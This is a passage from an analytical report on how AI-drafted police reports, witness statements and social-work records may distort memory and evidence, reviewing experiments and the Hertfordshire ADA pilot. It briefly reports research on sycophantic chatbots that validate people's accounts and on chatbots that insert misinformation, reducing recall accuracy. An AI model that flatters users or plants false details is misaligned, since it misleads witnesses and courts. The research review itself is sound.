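The established research closest to machine drafting is on officers who watch body-camera footage before or after writing. Adams and colleagues ran one of the most detailed experiments, with 97 students at the University of Sydney. Each student imagined being a police officer while watching a two-minute theft in a bar through a virtual-reality headset. They could look in any direction, while a simulated chest camera recorded part of the scene.

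A week later, half of the students wrote a statement from memory. Some students in each half then watched their own footage, and the rest watched a nature documentary. Finally, those who had written a statement could amend it, and the others wrote their first.

| Condition | Correct details | Incorrect details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote first, then watched footage and amended | 42.3 | 0.8 | 98.0% |
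| Watched footage, then wrote | 47.1 | 1.0 | 97.4% |
| Wrote first, watched documentary and could amend | 29.0 | 3.5 | 89.3% |
| Watched documentary, then wrote | 29.1 | 2.9 | 90.9% |

Watching footage made the statements much more complete and more accurate. The improvement might be smaller for officers who write on the day of an incident, since these students had a week to forget. The table also shows that writing before watching did little harm. The students who wrote, watched and then amended were as accurate as those who watched first, and the difference in completeness was not statistically significant.

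The students also deleted things they had seen. Adams and colleagues call this camera conformity. Students who wrote first and then watched their footage deleted an average of 2.3 correct details and only 0.7 incorrect ones. Students who watched the documentary deleted almost nothing. The University of Sydney's *Truth can be obscured by bodycam footage* (2020) gives an example. One participant turned to the side, saw a drug deal and described it accurately, but the chest camera missed it. After watching the footage, the participant deleted every detail of the deal.

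The evidence for camera conformity is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. The number of deletions varied greatly (the standard deviation was 5.1), so a few people probably made most of them, and the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042). Adams and colleagues also report that off-camera details made up 4 per cent of the correct details in the statements of students who had watched their footage, compared with 8 per cent for the others. But the students who had watched their footage reported many more details overall, and multiplying the averages gives roughly 1.8 off-camera details per statement for them against 2.3 for the others, which is a small difference.

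The experiment could not show whether the students' memories had changed or only their statements. The participant who deleted the drug deal had described it shortly before, so simple forgetting seems unlikely. Perhaps the footage made them doubt what they had seen, or they wanted their statement to match it. Either way, a reader of the amended statement would not learn about the deal. Writing a statement before watching the footage did not keep off-camera details in the final version, so those details are preserved only if somebody keeps the first version.

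Experiments with police officers support the finding that watching footage makes reports more accurate. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues had 11 officers write a use-of-force report from memory after training scenarios. The officers made an average of 2.6 minor and 5.4 moderate errors, and corrected many of them after watching their footage. *Researchers allow officers to watch BWC footage after writing an initial report*, by Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, summarises a larger field experiment in which about 100 Dutch officers arrested a somewhat aggressive suspect in a training exercise. Reports that officers wrote first and then revised with the footage became significantly more accurate and complete.

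Vredeveldt and Kesteloo also describe how footage could weaken memory. Recalling some details of an event can make related ones harder to recall, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. An officer who sees one of two getaway cars on video might describe it thoroughly and forget to mention the other.

These results apply only partly to machine drafts. Footage shows the scene again, which can bring back other memories, and it is usually accurate. A draft is a shorter, written account that may contain the model's errors. An officer could therefore change her account to match a draft, as she would with footage, but gain less accuracy from it.

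### A false report alongside real footage

Jones, Crozier and Strange ran the knife experiment that Discover described. They used real footage from Georgia of an officer hitting a drunk man with a baton, and falsely added a knife to the officer's report. In a separate check, all 43 people who watched the video said no knife was present.

In the first experiment in *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), 408 people answered six questions, each with at least one answer that matched a false report. People who only read the report chose such answers to about 3.5 of the six questions on average, people who only watched the video to about 0.3, and people who did both to about two. Whether they read the report before or after watching the video made no significant difference. A second experiment with 947 people gave similar results.

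The footage corrected some of the misinformation but left much of it in place. Some of what remained may not be false memory. Some questions were about why the officer might have been afraid, and a viewer could reasonably think the officer had seen a knife that the camera missed. Even so, the report changed how people explained the video, and those who received it judged the man more harshly than those who watched only the footage.

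These participants had not been at the scene, so the results apply less to the officer who signs a report than to people who review it, such as a juror or supervisor who receives the draft and the recording together.

### Whether a camera makes officers remember less

An officer who expects a machine to keep the record might pay less attention to the event. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. In some experiments, people remembered museum objects less well after photographing them.

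*Misplacing Memory* (Blaskovits, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) looked for this effect in 50 serving Canadian officers. Each answered a simulated domestic call that ended with a man shooting at the officer, who fired back. About half wore a body camera and expected to watch the footage before writing their accounts. The researchers then told these officers that the recording had failed.

Officers with cameras reported an average of 93 details and those without reported 89, and about 88 per cent of the details were accurate in both groups. Wearing a camera did not measurably weaken recall. But the groups were small and the officers varied widely, so the results are still compatible with a loss of about 15 details, by a rough calculation from the published averages. The officers' police force did not issue body cameras, so they may not have learned to depend on one. Officers who have used drafting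 software every day for years could behave differently.

The officers in each group also reported, on average, between four and five things that had never happened, even though they had seen no draft or footage and heard no other witness's account. Even an officer's unaided report will usually contain some errors.

### Should officers watch before they write?

American police departments can choose from three broad policies, according to the Department of Justice. They can bar officers from watching the recording, always let them watch it before they give an account, or take an initial account and let the officer add to it after watching, with the changes marked. Upturn calls its version of the last policy "clean reporting".

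Supporters of letting officers watch body camera footage before writing a report argue that the report should contain the best available facts. An officer under stress misses things, and the footage can correct her. *Should Police Be Able to Review Their Body Cam Footage?* adds that footage is no different from the notes, photographs and information from colleagues that officers already combine with memory. Many reports are written that way, but this is at least as good a reason to name the source of each fact as it is to let officers watch first. A reader can use a report with several sources if the officer shows which facts came from the video.

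The accuracy argument is strong against banning officers from watching footage, but much weaker against having them write first and watch afterwards, because the Sydney students gained nearly all the accuracy benefit that way. Departments would lose some time and have to keep two versions, but they would have an account of what the officer perceived.

Officers also object to withholding the footage because they fear inconsistencies between their accounts and the video. Police Magazine calls the practice "a trap". Pezdek answers that nothing should happen to an officer just because her memory differs from the video. This would be fair, but juries and the public may still hold the difference against her.

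In the first of two experiments, Anderson and colleagues gave 1,372 people a report in which an officer shot a man he believed had a knife. They told some participants that the footage matched the report and some that it did not. Those who heard about a mismatch trusted the report less, and 46 per cent of them thought a court should convict the officer if he stood trial, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

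That difference probably overstates the effect of inconsistency. The consistent group learned that a knife was visible in the video and the inconsistent group learned that none was, so some people in the inconsistent group may have favoured a guilty verdict because the man seemed unarmed. In the second experiment, 208 people watched the real baton footage, in which no knife is visible. Hearing of a mismatch still reduced their trust in the report but had no clear effect on whether they wanted to punish the officer. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a beating may have seemed less serious than a shooting. The smaller sample could also have hidden an effect.

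Participants in both experiments thought it more reasonable for officers to write the report before watching the footage (an average of 6.1 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale in the first). Yet in the first experiment, the order made no difference to how much they trusted the report. An officer who writes first therefore risks a visible mismatch with the footage and isn't trusted more for giving an independent account. This gives officers a reason to watch first, even if a court would learn more if they wrote first.

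*Police recruits' perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage* (Deck, Porter and colleagues, 2025) found that recruits saw advantages both in watching the footage before writing a report and in writing the report first. Their views suggest that watching first suits a full account of the incident, while writing first suits an inquiry into what the officer remembered and thought. A report on a use of force has to serve both purposes, which is a good reason for officers to write an initial account before watching the footage and add to it afterwards.

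### Trained officers and stress

Training does not make people immune to misinformation. Loftus and colleagues describe a 2013 study of military personnel who went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation as part of their training. Some later received false information about it, and they misidentified the interrogator or remembered a weapon or a telephone that had not been in the room. The participants were not police officers, but the study is probably the best evidence that later suggestion can change a trained person's memory of even a highly stressful event.

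Very high stress during an event tends to reduce the accuracy of memory, while stress shortly afterwards can sometimes strengthen it. A 2016 study by Hope and colleagues, which Blaskovits and colleagues cite, found that officers who took an active part in a firearms scenario reported fewer details than officers who only watched, partly because they were under more stress. But in the Canadian experiment, differences in heart rate did not predict how much officers remembered, although the officers' peak rates averaged 149 beats a minute.

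Tests with police officers support the claims that footage corrects errors and that an early statement protects against colleagues' mistakes. The evidence that people delete true details after watching footage comes from students, who felt little danger and had no career at stake. Much of the basic research on misinformation also relied on such students, and the studies of forced guessing and of mismatched reports used ordinary volunteers. Results from volunteers apply reasonably well to jurors but less well to an officer who has just handcuffed someone.

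Adams and colleagues note that direct comparisons have found no consistent difference between the memories of officers and students. They suspect that officers would be more inclined than students to make a statement match the camera footage, because officers fear scrutiny when the two differ.

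## Experiments on memory with AI drafts and chatbots

Psychologists have begun to repeat the classic misinformation experiments with text from language models, and at least one team has used a police report. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was accurate for some and contained misinformation for others. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

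People who read the misleading report remembered the incident less accurately and judged it differently. The effects were strongest in people who identified strongly with the police. Officers presumably identify with the police more than most people do, so they might be more vulnerable to misleading reports. But the finding may not apply to officers, because they know how their colleagues write reports, whereas civilians who identify with the police may just trust them.

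Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: having people actively look for errors in the report, and having them watch body-worn camera footage. The journal abstract describes these as "largely effective", but the team's conference abstract from May 2026, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, calls the protection "partial". Both could be right. For example, if a misleading report cut correct answers from 80 to 60 per cent and a safeguard brought them back to 75, it would have undone most of the damage but not all.

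Footage can help correct only the details it shows. In the night stop, it could help correct a draft that said the driver got out before the officer's order, but not one that said his hand was in the console. Looking for errors is closer to what an officer is supposed to do before signing, although the participants checked only one report and an officer may have several to check in a shift.

The main weakness of the experiment is that all the participants first learned of the incident from a written summary, then read a second written account a day later. Two written accounts are probably easier to confuse than a written account and an experience, so the effect could look larger than it would be for a real witness. It could also look smaller, because the summary stated its details plainly, while a real witness may have only glimpsed the disputed detail.

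### The wrong road sign

Participants in Sim, Eiger and Kohno's *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026) watched one of two animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The clips differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary of the clip and answered 12 questions, each with two possible answers. The experiment closely follows one that Loftus, Miller and Burns published in 1978.

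Of the 331 people who completed both sessions, 328 passed the attention checks. In the test, 83.6 per cent of participants chose the correct sign when the summary had named it, but only 44.8 per cent did when the summary had named the wrong one, which is worse than guessing. Nearly everyone (96.6 per cent) remembered whether the scene took place by day or night, so they had not forgotten the whole clip, though this question was much easier.

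The 38.8-percentage-point gap probably overstates the harm from the misleading summary, because the comparison group had just read the right answer in the accurate one. If 65 per cent of people would have chosen correctly without any summary, the accurate summary raised that share by about 19 points and the misleading one lowered it by about 20.

A simple model gives a rough idea of what the participants were doing. Suppose a share m remember the sign whatever they read, a share s go along with the summary, and a share g guess and are right half the time:

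accurate summary: m + s + g/2 = 0.836

misleading summary: m + g/2 = 0.448

Since the three shares add up to one, s is about 39 per cent, g about 33 per cent and m about 28 per cent. Some of the 39 per cent may have had an accurate memory that the summary altered. Others may have missed the sign and relied on the summary because the test required an answer. An officer in court can say that she does not remember, so a test without that option may overstate how often she would repeat a draft's mistake.

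Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether researchers told people that an AI or a human had written the summary. People who trusted AI less, or knew more about it, were no better protected. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports a similar result from two experiments with 1,223 people, which tested reasoning instead of memory. A misleading article influenced readers whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A general disclaimer had no effect, and a stronger advance warning reduced trust in AI without significantly reducing the article's influence. Correcting the specific misinformation worked better. Knowing that software wrote her draft may therefore give an officer little protection unless she also knows which sentence to doubt.

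In the memory experiment, the researchers edited AI-generated summaries so that they named the wrong sign, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). They studied the models' own mistakes separately, by having ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise both clips five times. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

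The experiment did not test how those failures affect memory. Someone who watched a car hit a pedestrian would probably notice if the summary left out the collision, but could easily accept a wrong road sign. The error counts also come from two clips, one prompt and models that are no longer the best available. They are a poor guide to Draft One, which works from audio.

### Chatbots with planted misinformation

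Earlier experiments used chatbots designed to mislead people. Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed people footage of an armed robbery and then had some of them answer misleading questions from a survey or a chatbot. One question, quoted in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, was whether there was a security camera near where the robbers parked their car. The robbers had no car, but about a third of the people who answered misleading questions later recalled one, and the false memory persisted a week later. A language-model chatbot produced more false memories than the other methods.

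A chatbot may influence a witness more than a survey does because it can respond to what the witness says. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Zaragoza and colleagues, who found that confirming a witness's forced guesses increased false memories. Milne and May, in *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, describe ongoing research in which sycophantic AI that validated and elaborated on people's accounts made their recall less accurate. They give no figures, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge. If the result holds up, sycophancy could affect the witness's memory as well as the text.

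*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a later experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues that tested reading and conversation separately. Each of 180 people read an article on one of three subjects, such as shoplifting in the United Kingdom. After a short filler task, four groups of 36 either read a summary by GPT-4o or discussed the article with it, while a fifth group did neither. The model inserted false points in two of the first four groups. All participants then said whether particular points had appeared in the article, with "unsure" as an option.

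People who talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest true ones. They were also the least confident in what they remembered. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than no summary, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

This seems to conflict with the road-sign experiment, in which a misleading summary had a large effect. The groups here were much smaller, so a real effect could have gone undetected. People could also answer "unsure", and they had read the article only minutes earlier. The timing fits older research on fading memories. SmarterArticles notes that in the 1978 experiments, misleading information did more harm just before the test than straight after the event. Sim, Eiger and Kohno presented their summary a day or two after the clip and just before the test, which is close to the worst case.

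An officer may read the same wrong sentence when she edits the draft and again when she rereads her report before testifying.

### Writing a statement with GPT-4

In most of these studies, people read or heard someone else's version and did not write a statement of their own. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to drafting a report. In that study, 28 people watched a confusing 36-second surveillance video of a shop robbery, waited 15 minutes, and then wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used the default model. The other 15 used a version with instructions based on guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses, so that it would ask "What color was the vehicle?" but not "Was the vehicle red?"

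An hour after finishing, the participants answered 50 factual questions. The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 24.23 for the default version and 24.20 for the guided one. With so few people, though, the results are compatible with a true difference of about three and a half points in either direction.

Both groups disapproved of the intruder, the default group somewhat more. The default group gave him an average score of 8.15 and the guided group 10.00 (p = 0.043), on a scale that apparently runs from 3 to 21, with higher scores more favourable. The researchers suggest that unguided use of the model amplified people's biases. But they compared the groups on four measures of opinion, and if there were no real differences, four independent comparisons would produce at least one result with p < 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

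In the guided group, people who felt they had a clear picture of the event also tended to remember it better (a correlation of 0.55). This wasn't true in the default group, where people who felt sure of the event tended instead to trust the model's output. It would be useful if careful questions made confidence a better guide to accuracy, but with only 15 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to very strong.

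The study by Zhou and colleagues cannot show whether using GPT-4 helped or harmed memory, because it had no comparison group without AI. They did not test memory before the writing began, because their pilot suggested that testing could itself change what people remembered. The pilot also showed that recall kept changing without any AI, so some change would have happened anyway.

The interviews are more informative than the scores. Participants noticed when the model added sounds to a silent video. They were much less sure about plausible additions, such as the number of people or their clothing, and tended to blame their own poor memory. One participant found details in the text that the model might have added, but "just didn't know how to correct it". An officer could have the same difficulty with a draft that puts the driver's hand near the console. She would delete an obvious error, such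 as a frog, but might be unsure about the hand because the console is a plausible place for it.

Neutral questions can also change an account. A participant in the guided group said that "it is possible a person fell" had turned into "a person wearing black pants fell" after the chatbot asked for more detail. The new sentence is more specific and no longer hedged, although the model did not write it. The question may have brought back a real memory, or the participant may have filled a gap. Another participant said that because the chatbot had not said the answer was wrong, "I just assumed that I was right".

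### A chatbot that took the first account

A chatbot can also help a witness remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 members of the public watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave an initial account to an interviewer, a third typed one to a chatbot called ChatCharlie, and the rest gave none. A week later, an interviewer questioned all of them in depth.

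| Initial account | Correct details a week later | Errors | Invented details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| To an interviewer | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

A week later, both groups that had given an initial account remembered far more than the group that had not, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Accuracy improved by about four percentage points. Dando and Adam also state that initial accounts reduced the number of invented details, but their averages show the fewest in the group that gave no initial account. This discrepancy does not affect the gain in correct details, which is much larger.

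Unlike drafting software, ChatCharlie asks set questions based on British police guidance and stores the answers as the witness typed them, without suggesting what happened or turning the answers into a narrative. The benefit probably came from recalling the event early, which would explain why a human interviewer did about as well.

This result weakens any claim that chatbots are bad for memory in general. It also counts against having the AI draft first, because an officer who starts from a finished narrative may skip the early recall that helped these witnesses. But the participants received no false information during the week, so the experiment does not show that an initial account would have protected them from a misleading draft. The better evidence for such protection comes from the officers who wrote their own statements before conferring and did not pick up their colleagues' errors.

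Dando and Adam also found that people's confidence did not predict their accuracy, which is another reason for caution about the guided group in Zhou and colleagues' much smaller study.

### How far this applies to officers

None of these experiments tested people on an encounter they had taken part in. The officer in the night stop did take part, and she will probably remember handcuffing the driver whatever the draft contains. But a detail such as what he did with his hand can decide a dispute over force, and she may have been looking at his face when he leaned. She could easily remember his hand as poorly as Sim, Eiger and Kohno's participants remembered the road sign.

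An officer also normally sees the draft within hours, rather than a day or two later. The evidence on timing suggests this would reduce the effect, though nobody seems to have measured by how much with AI text. She can replay the recording if her account allows it. She also has to sign the report, and signing a false one can damage her career, whereas a volunteer who picks the wrong road sign loses nothing. That should make her more careful, at least with errors that could get her into trouble. She has less reason to object to an error that makes her use of force look more reasonable.

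Repetition puts her at greater risk of being misled, as it made false details more misleading in the older burglary experiment. Most of the volunteers read one misleading text once, but she reads the draft, edits it, signs it and goes back to it before a hearing.

Most drafts should also be more accurate than the texts in these experiments, so a draft could improve an officer's recall overall while making her more likely to be wrong where the draft is wrong. Suppose a lawyer will later ask her 20 questions about the stop, and without a draft she would answer 13 (65 per cent) correctly. Her draft is right on 19 of the points and wrong on one. If the rates from the road-sign experiment applied to every question, she would now get about 16 right (19 × 0.836 + 0.448 ≈ 16.3). A vendor could truthfully report that the draft had improved her recall. But her chance of being right about the mistaken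 point would have fallen from 65 to 45 per cent, and if that point is the driver's hand, her better answers to the other questions would do little to help him. The extra correct answers would also come from the draft, so they would add nothing to the recording.

A plausible error in a draft can probably change what an officer later reports about something she barely noticed. The experiments do not show that drafts commonly change her memory of the main events, and figures such as 44.8 per cent should not be applied to police reports. The effect could range from trivial to serious, depending on how often drafts get such barely noticed details wrong.

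### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could stage the night stop with serving officers and an actor as the driver. The actor would reach for his licence the same way each time, out of view of the officer's chest camera, while a hidden camera recorded his hand. An hour later, the researchers would randomly assign each officer to write a report from memory, edit an AI draft, or give a recorded account and then edit an AI draft.

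The drafts would be mostly accurate, with a few planted errors. One might move the driver's hand to the console, another leave out his remark about the licence, and another attribute the partner's words to the officer. The researchers would rotate these errors so that each detail was right in some drafts and wrong in others. They could then compare how well officers remembered the same detail after a correct draft and after a wrong one. Officers who wrote from memory would provide a baseline for measuring how much a correct draft helps and how much a wrong one harms.

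A week later, an interviewer who did not know the officer's group would ask her what she had seen, starting with open questions and accepting "I don't know" as an answer. The interviewer would also ask whether she had seen, heard or read each detail. Finally, the interviewer would tell her that some drafts had contained errors and let her change her answers, which would help distinguish deference to the draft from a confused memory. Some officers would return after six months, and half of those would reread their signed reports first, as they would before a trial.

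The experiment would need many more officers than the 50 in the Canadian study of body cameras. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent correct on a single detail, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, each group would need about 290 people:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

Three groups would need close to 900 officers. Planting several changes in each draft would reduce that number, though not in proportion to the number of changes, because some officers have better memories than others.

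If officers who only edited drafts later described the planted reach as something they had seen, and those who wrote from memory rarely did, the concern about contaminated memory would be well founded. If officers who gave an account first resisted the error, departments could avoid much of the harm by having officers give their account before editing the draft. If all three groups remembered the hand equally well, Stanley's argument about memory would be much weaker. The argument about sources would still hold, because an officer can remember the stop accurately and still sign a report that contains little of that memory.

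## Records in which one person writes down another's account

The officer in the night stop experiences the event, writes the account and signs it. Different people can fill these three roles. Suppose the driver complains the next day, and another officer interviews him and types up a statement for him to sign. The driver experienced the stop and signs the statement, but the officer chooses the words. In social workers' notes on families and doctors' notes on patients, one person describes another's experience and signs the account.

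When an officer drafts her own report, a model that leans towards her view exaggerates something she already believes, and a lawyer can question her about it. When an officer writes down a driver's account, the same leaning makes the driver appear to share the view of the police. If the interviewer's notes described him as slow to obey, the draft might have him admit that he "did not comply at first." A court could then treat him as a separate source who agrees with the police, even though the admission came from the interviewer's notes. He could refuse to sign, but he might not notice the phrase, or might assume that formal statements have to sound like that.

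*R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, involved an extreme example of one person writing another's account. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) explains that a police officer in England gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells a sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. The officer asked for a text that would meet the higher category of harm in the sentencing guideline and "make a judge or reader weep".

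The sentencing judge saw what kind of document it was and relied on only two facts from it, that the attacker had worn a balaclava and that the victim had feared he meant to kill her. She had given both in her interview. The Court of Appeal found that the statement had not lengthened the 44-month sentence, but it called the officer's use of AI "deplorable".

Dolan and Hill argue that the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, not to the software. Officers in England and Wales often write statements for witnesses, which is proper as long as the contents reflect the witness's "own uninfluenced evidence" and the witness reads or hears the statement before adopting it. Copilot followed an improper instruction, so the case doesn't show whether software changes a witness's account when nobody asks it to.

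### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire Constabulary, a police force north of London, tested software that drafts statements from interviews with victims of domestic abuse. An officer interviewed the victim by video call, and a program called ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant) transcribed the audio and drafted a first-person statement in two or three minutes. The officer then corrected the draft and agreed on a final version with the victim, who signed it electronically.

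Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, assessed the first version of ADA for the Open University. They interviewed three officers who had used it, as well as senior officers, support staff and the developer. They compared 14 statements by ADA with 8 that officers wrote without AI. The force had paused the trial by then, so the statements came from test transcripts and closed cases.

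| Average per statement | ADA | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Letters per word | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.1 | 63.1 |

ADA made fewer grammar errors and wrote shorter sentences, yet its statements were harder to read. The formula for the Flesch score shows why:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

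Based on the averages, ADA's words had about 1.59 syllables each and the officers' about 1.38. ADA's shorter sentences raised its score by about 8 points, but its longer words lowered it by about 18.

Long words matter here because a witness statement should be in the witness's own words. A program that classifies writing styles labelled ADA's statements "academic prose" six times as often as the officers', and never labelled them conversation. One officer remembered a draft containing the word "insidious", which the victim had not used. But the officers' statements weren't transcripts either, and the evaluation did not measure how many of the witness's own words appeared in each set. The samples were small, and few of the statements were matched pairs, so some of the differences could come from the incidents described.

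ADA also invented details. One draft included the sentence "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although the witness had not described anyone. Another gave 18:00 as the time of a threat, though the witness had mentioned no time. A third added that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view of two people outside a house.

Police statements often need details like these. Since *R v Turnbull* (1976), English courts hearing cases that depend on a disputed identification have examined how well the witness could see. An invented clear view could make a weak identification look strong. An invented description could also hurt an honest witness, because the defence can point out that the real woman is tall and blonde.

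These examples come from an error log that users kept. The log cannot be used to calculate an error rate because it contains only the errors that somebody noticed, and an interviewer checking a draft from memory may not notice an extra detail. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that the developers had removed most of the hallucinations by the end, although some early fixes caused new errors.

The evaluation also includes passages that ADA and an officer wrote from the same interview. The officer wrote that a man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand when she called the emergency services, but ADA wrote that he took the phone and disconnected the call. ADA also wrote that he had attempted to strangle her, while the officer wrote that he had put his hands around her neck but "didn't squeeze". Strangulation has been a separate offence in England and Wales since 2022, so that difference could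 affect the charge. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird do not report which version of the phone incident matched the recording, so ADA's may have been the correct one.

The software also influenced the interviews. One officer began asking questions in the order of the finished statement, which saved editing, but others worried that interviews would become "quite robotic". Officers could also type their observations of a victim's demeanour into the draft, so an officer's perception could end up in the victim's first-person account.

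Some officers, though, said they could look at the victim instead of typing, and an officer with dyslexia found it easier to build rapport. Victims who feel that someone is listening may give a fuller account, which would count in ADA's favour. But the evaluation included no interviews with victims. DESIblitz, reporting on the trial, quoted a rape victim from Kent who asked, "How could you trust it was taking down what has been said?"

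One user of ADA called its effect on equality "a completely neutral zone", but nobody had tested this. Fourteen statements would be far too few to show whether drafts differed by the victim's sex or dialect.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that the first version had not proved itself on quality or time saved, but they supported testing a second. Later versions may well be better, but in June 2026 police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements because of doubts about accuracy, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, argues that somebody has to be responsible for establishing that the information is accurate and traceable, and that having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough.

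The pause may not last. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, expect a new national centre for AI in policing to speed up adoption, and they list witness statements among the possible uses. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics, who disagreed about using AI to transcribe or translate calls, statements and interviews. Of the five groups that rated this use, one thought it low risk, three thought it medium risk, and one thought police should not use it at all.

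### What a changed statement can do to a case

Calder and colleagues examine how such changes could affect a criminal case in England and Wales. They identify 17 risks of using language models in policing and give 42 examples. A few of the examples are real, including ADA's description of the woman, but most are things they reason could happen, and they do not estimate how often.

A person's exact words can be part of the offence. If a man said "I'll kill you", he may have committed the offence of threatening to kill, but "you'll be sorry" is much weaker evidence of it. A statement that says only that he "threatened" the witness doesn't show which he said. Safeguards in a model may also remove obscenities. An early version of ADA replaced swear words with asterisks, although a witness statement should quote an offender's language in full.

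Dialect and slang create similar problems. Calder and colleagues warn that software may omit or garble a local name for a person or a drug. They also expect more errors with children, people with learning difficulties and people who speak English as a second language. These witnesses could seem less credible in court if their own way of describing events does not match the fluent statement written for them.

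A rewrite can also remove signs of emotion. A transcript doesn't record the sound of a terrified victim's voice, and a formal summary may drop the broken sentences that conveyed her fear. In *Gibson*, the model exaggerated emotion because the officer asked it to. In either case, a reader learns less about how the victim felt.

Officers' own statements are also at risk, because a model could make two officers' accounts of the same incident nearly identical. Officers often use similar stock phrases already, but a defence lawyer could suggest that such close matches showed collusion. In the night stop, if both officers signed statements that the driver "made a sudden movement towards the centre console", they might have agreed on a story or only used the same software. Matching phrases would become weaker evidence of collusion, and honest officers would find it harder to show that they had written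 separately.

Calder and colleagues also point out that if nobody can produce the prompts, a court may ask whether a generated statement gives the officer's version of events or a vulnerable witness's. The prompt in *Gibson* made the answer obvious. Without it, a court would have had to judge from the style of the text.

Calder and colleagues cite figures showing that 73 per cent of cases in magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea, so many errors will never come up in cross-examination. An invented detail in a witness statement could pass into the police summary of the case and then influence the sentence and later assessments of how dangerous the offender is.

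### Social-work records

Social workers in the UK use similar software to turn conversations into records. CARE (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body unconnected to the Hertfordshire tool, found 85 local authorities using it. The person described in such a record usually has less control over it than a witness has over a statement.

| Record | Whose experience | Who edits the draft | Who approves it | How the subject can correct it |
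|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness statement | The witness | The officer, with the witness | The witness | Before signing |
| Social-work record | The person receiving care, and the social worker | The social worker | The social worker | By asking the council |
| Clinical note | The patient, and the clinician | The clinician | The clinician | By asking the practice or hospital |

UK data-protection law lets people ask for a copy of their records and ask to have inaccurate facts corrected. But they first have to find out that a record is wrong, and by then other professionals may have relied on it for months.

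The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social-care law. Some interviewees described drafts that contained gibberish or false warnings of suicidal thoughts. If a parent says "I can't go on like this" about a damp flat, the draft could include such a warning, and someone who reads the file later might make decisions about the children because of it.

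Interviews can show that such errors happen but not how often. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that people's views varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Councils have not established the error rate through their own tests. The institute describes current approaches to evaluation as "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. There appears to be no published error rate for these tools in real social work.

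For now, individual social workers are fully accountable for what AI tools produce, despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). Many still like the software. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice* that it could give them considerably more time with the people in their care, which would benefit those people. But social workers who welcome the time saved have to spend some of it looking for errors that mostly affect someone else.

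A 2025 study by Sam Rickman on long-term care, cited by Calder and colleagues, found that summaries of care records differed in emphasis depending on the subject's gender. Councils use these records to decide how much help someone needs. If summaries gave less space to women's physical needs, for example, women could receive less care even if nothing in their files was false. Researchers can test for this by changing "he" to "she" throughout a record and comparing the summaries. A similar test for dialect would need actors to record the same conversation in different accents and idioms, and nobody seems to have published one for British social-work tools.

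### Clinical notes

Medicine has better measurements. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. According to CARE, 98 per cent of British family doctors have access to AI transcription through one company's platform, though they may not all use it.

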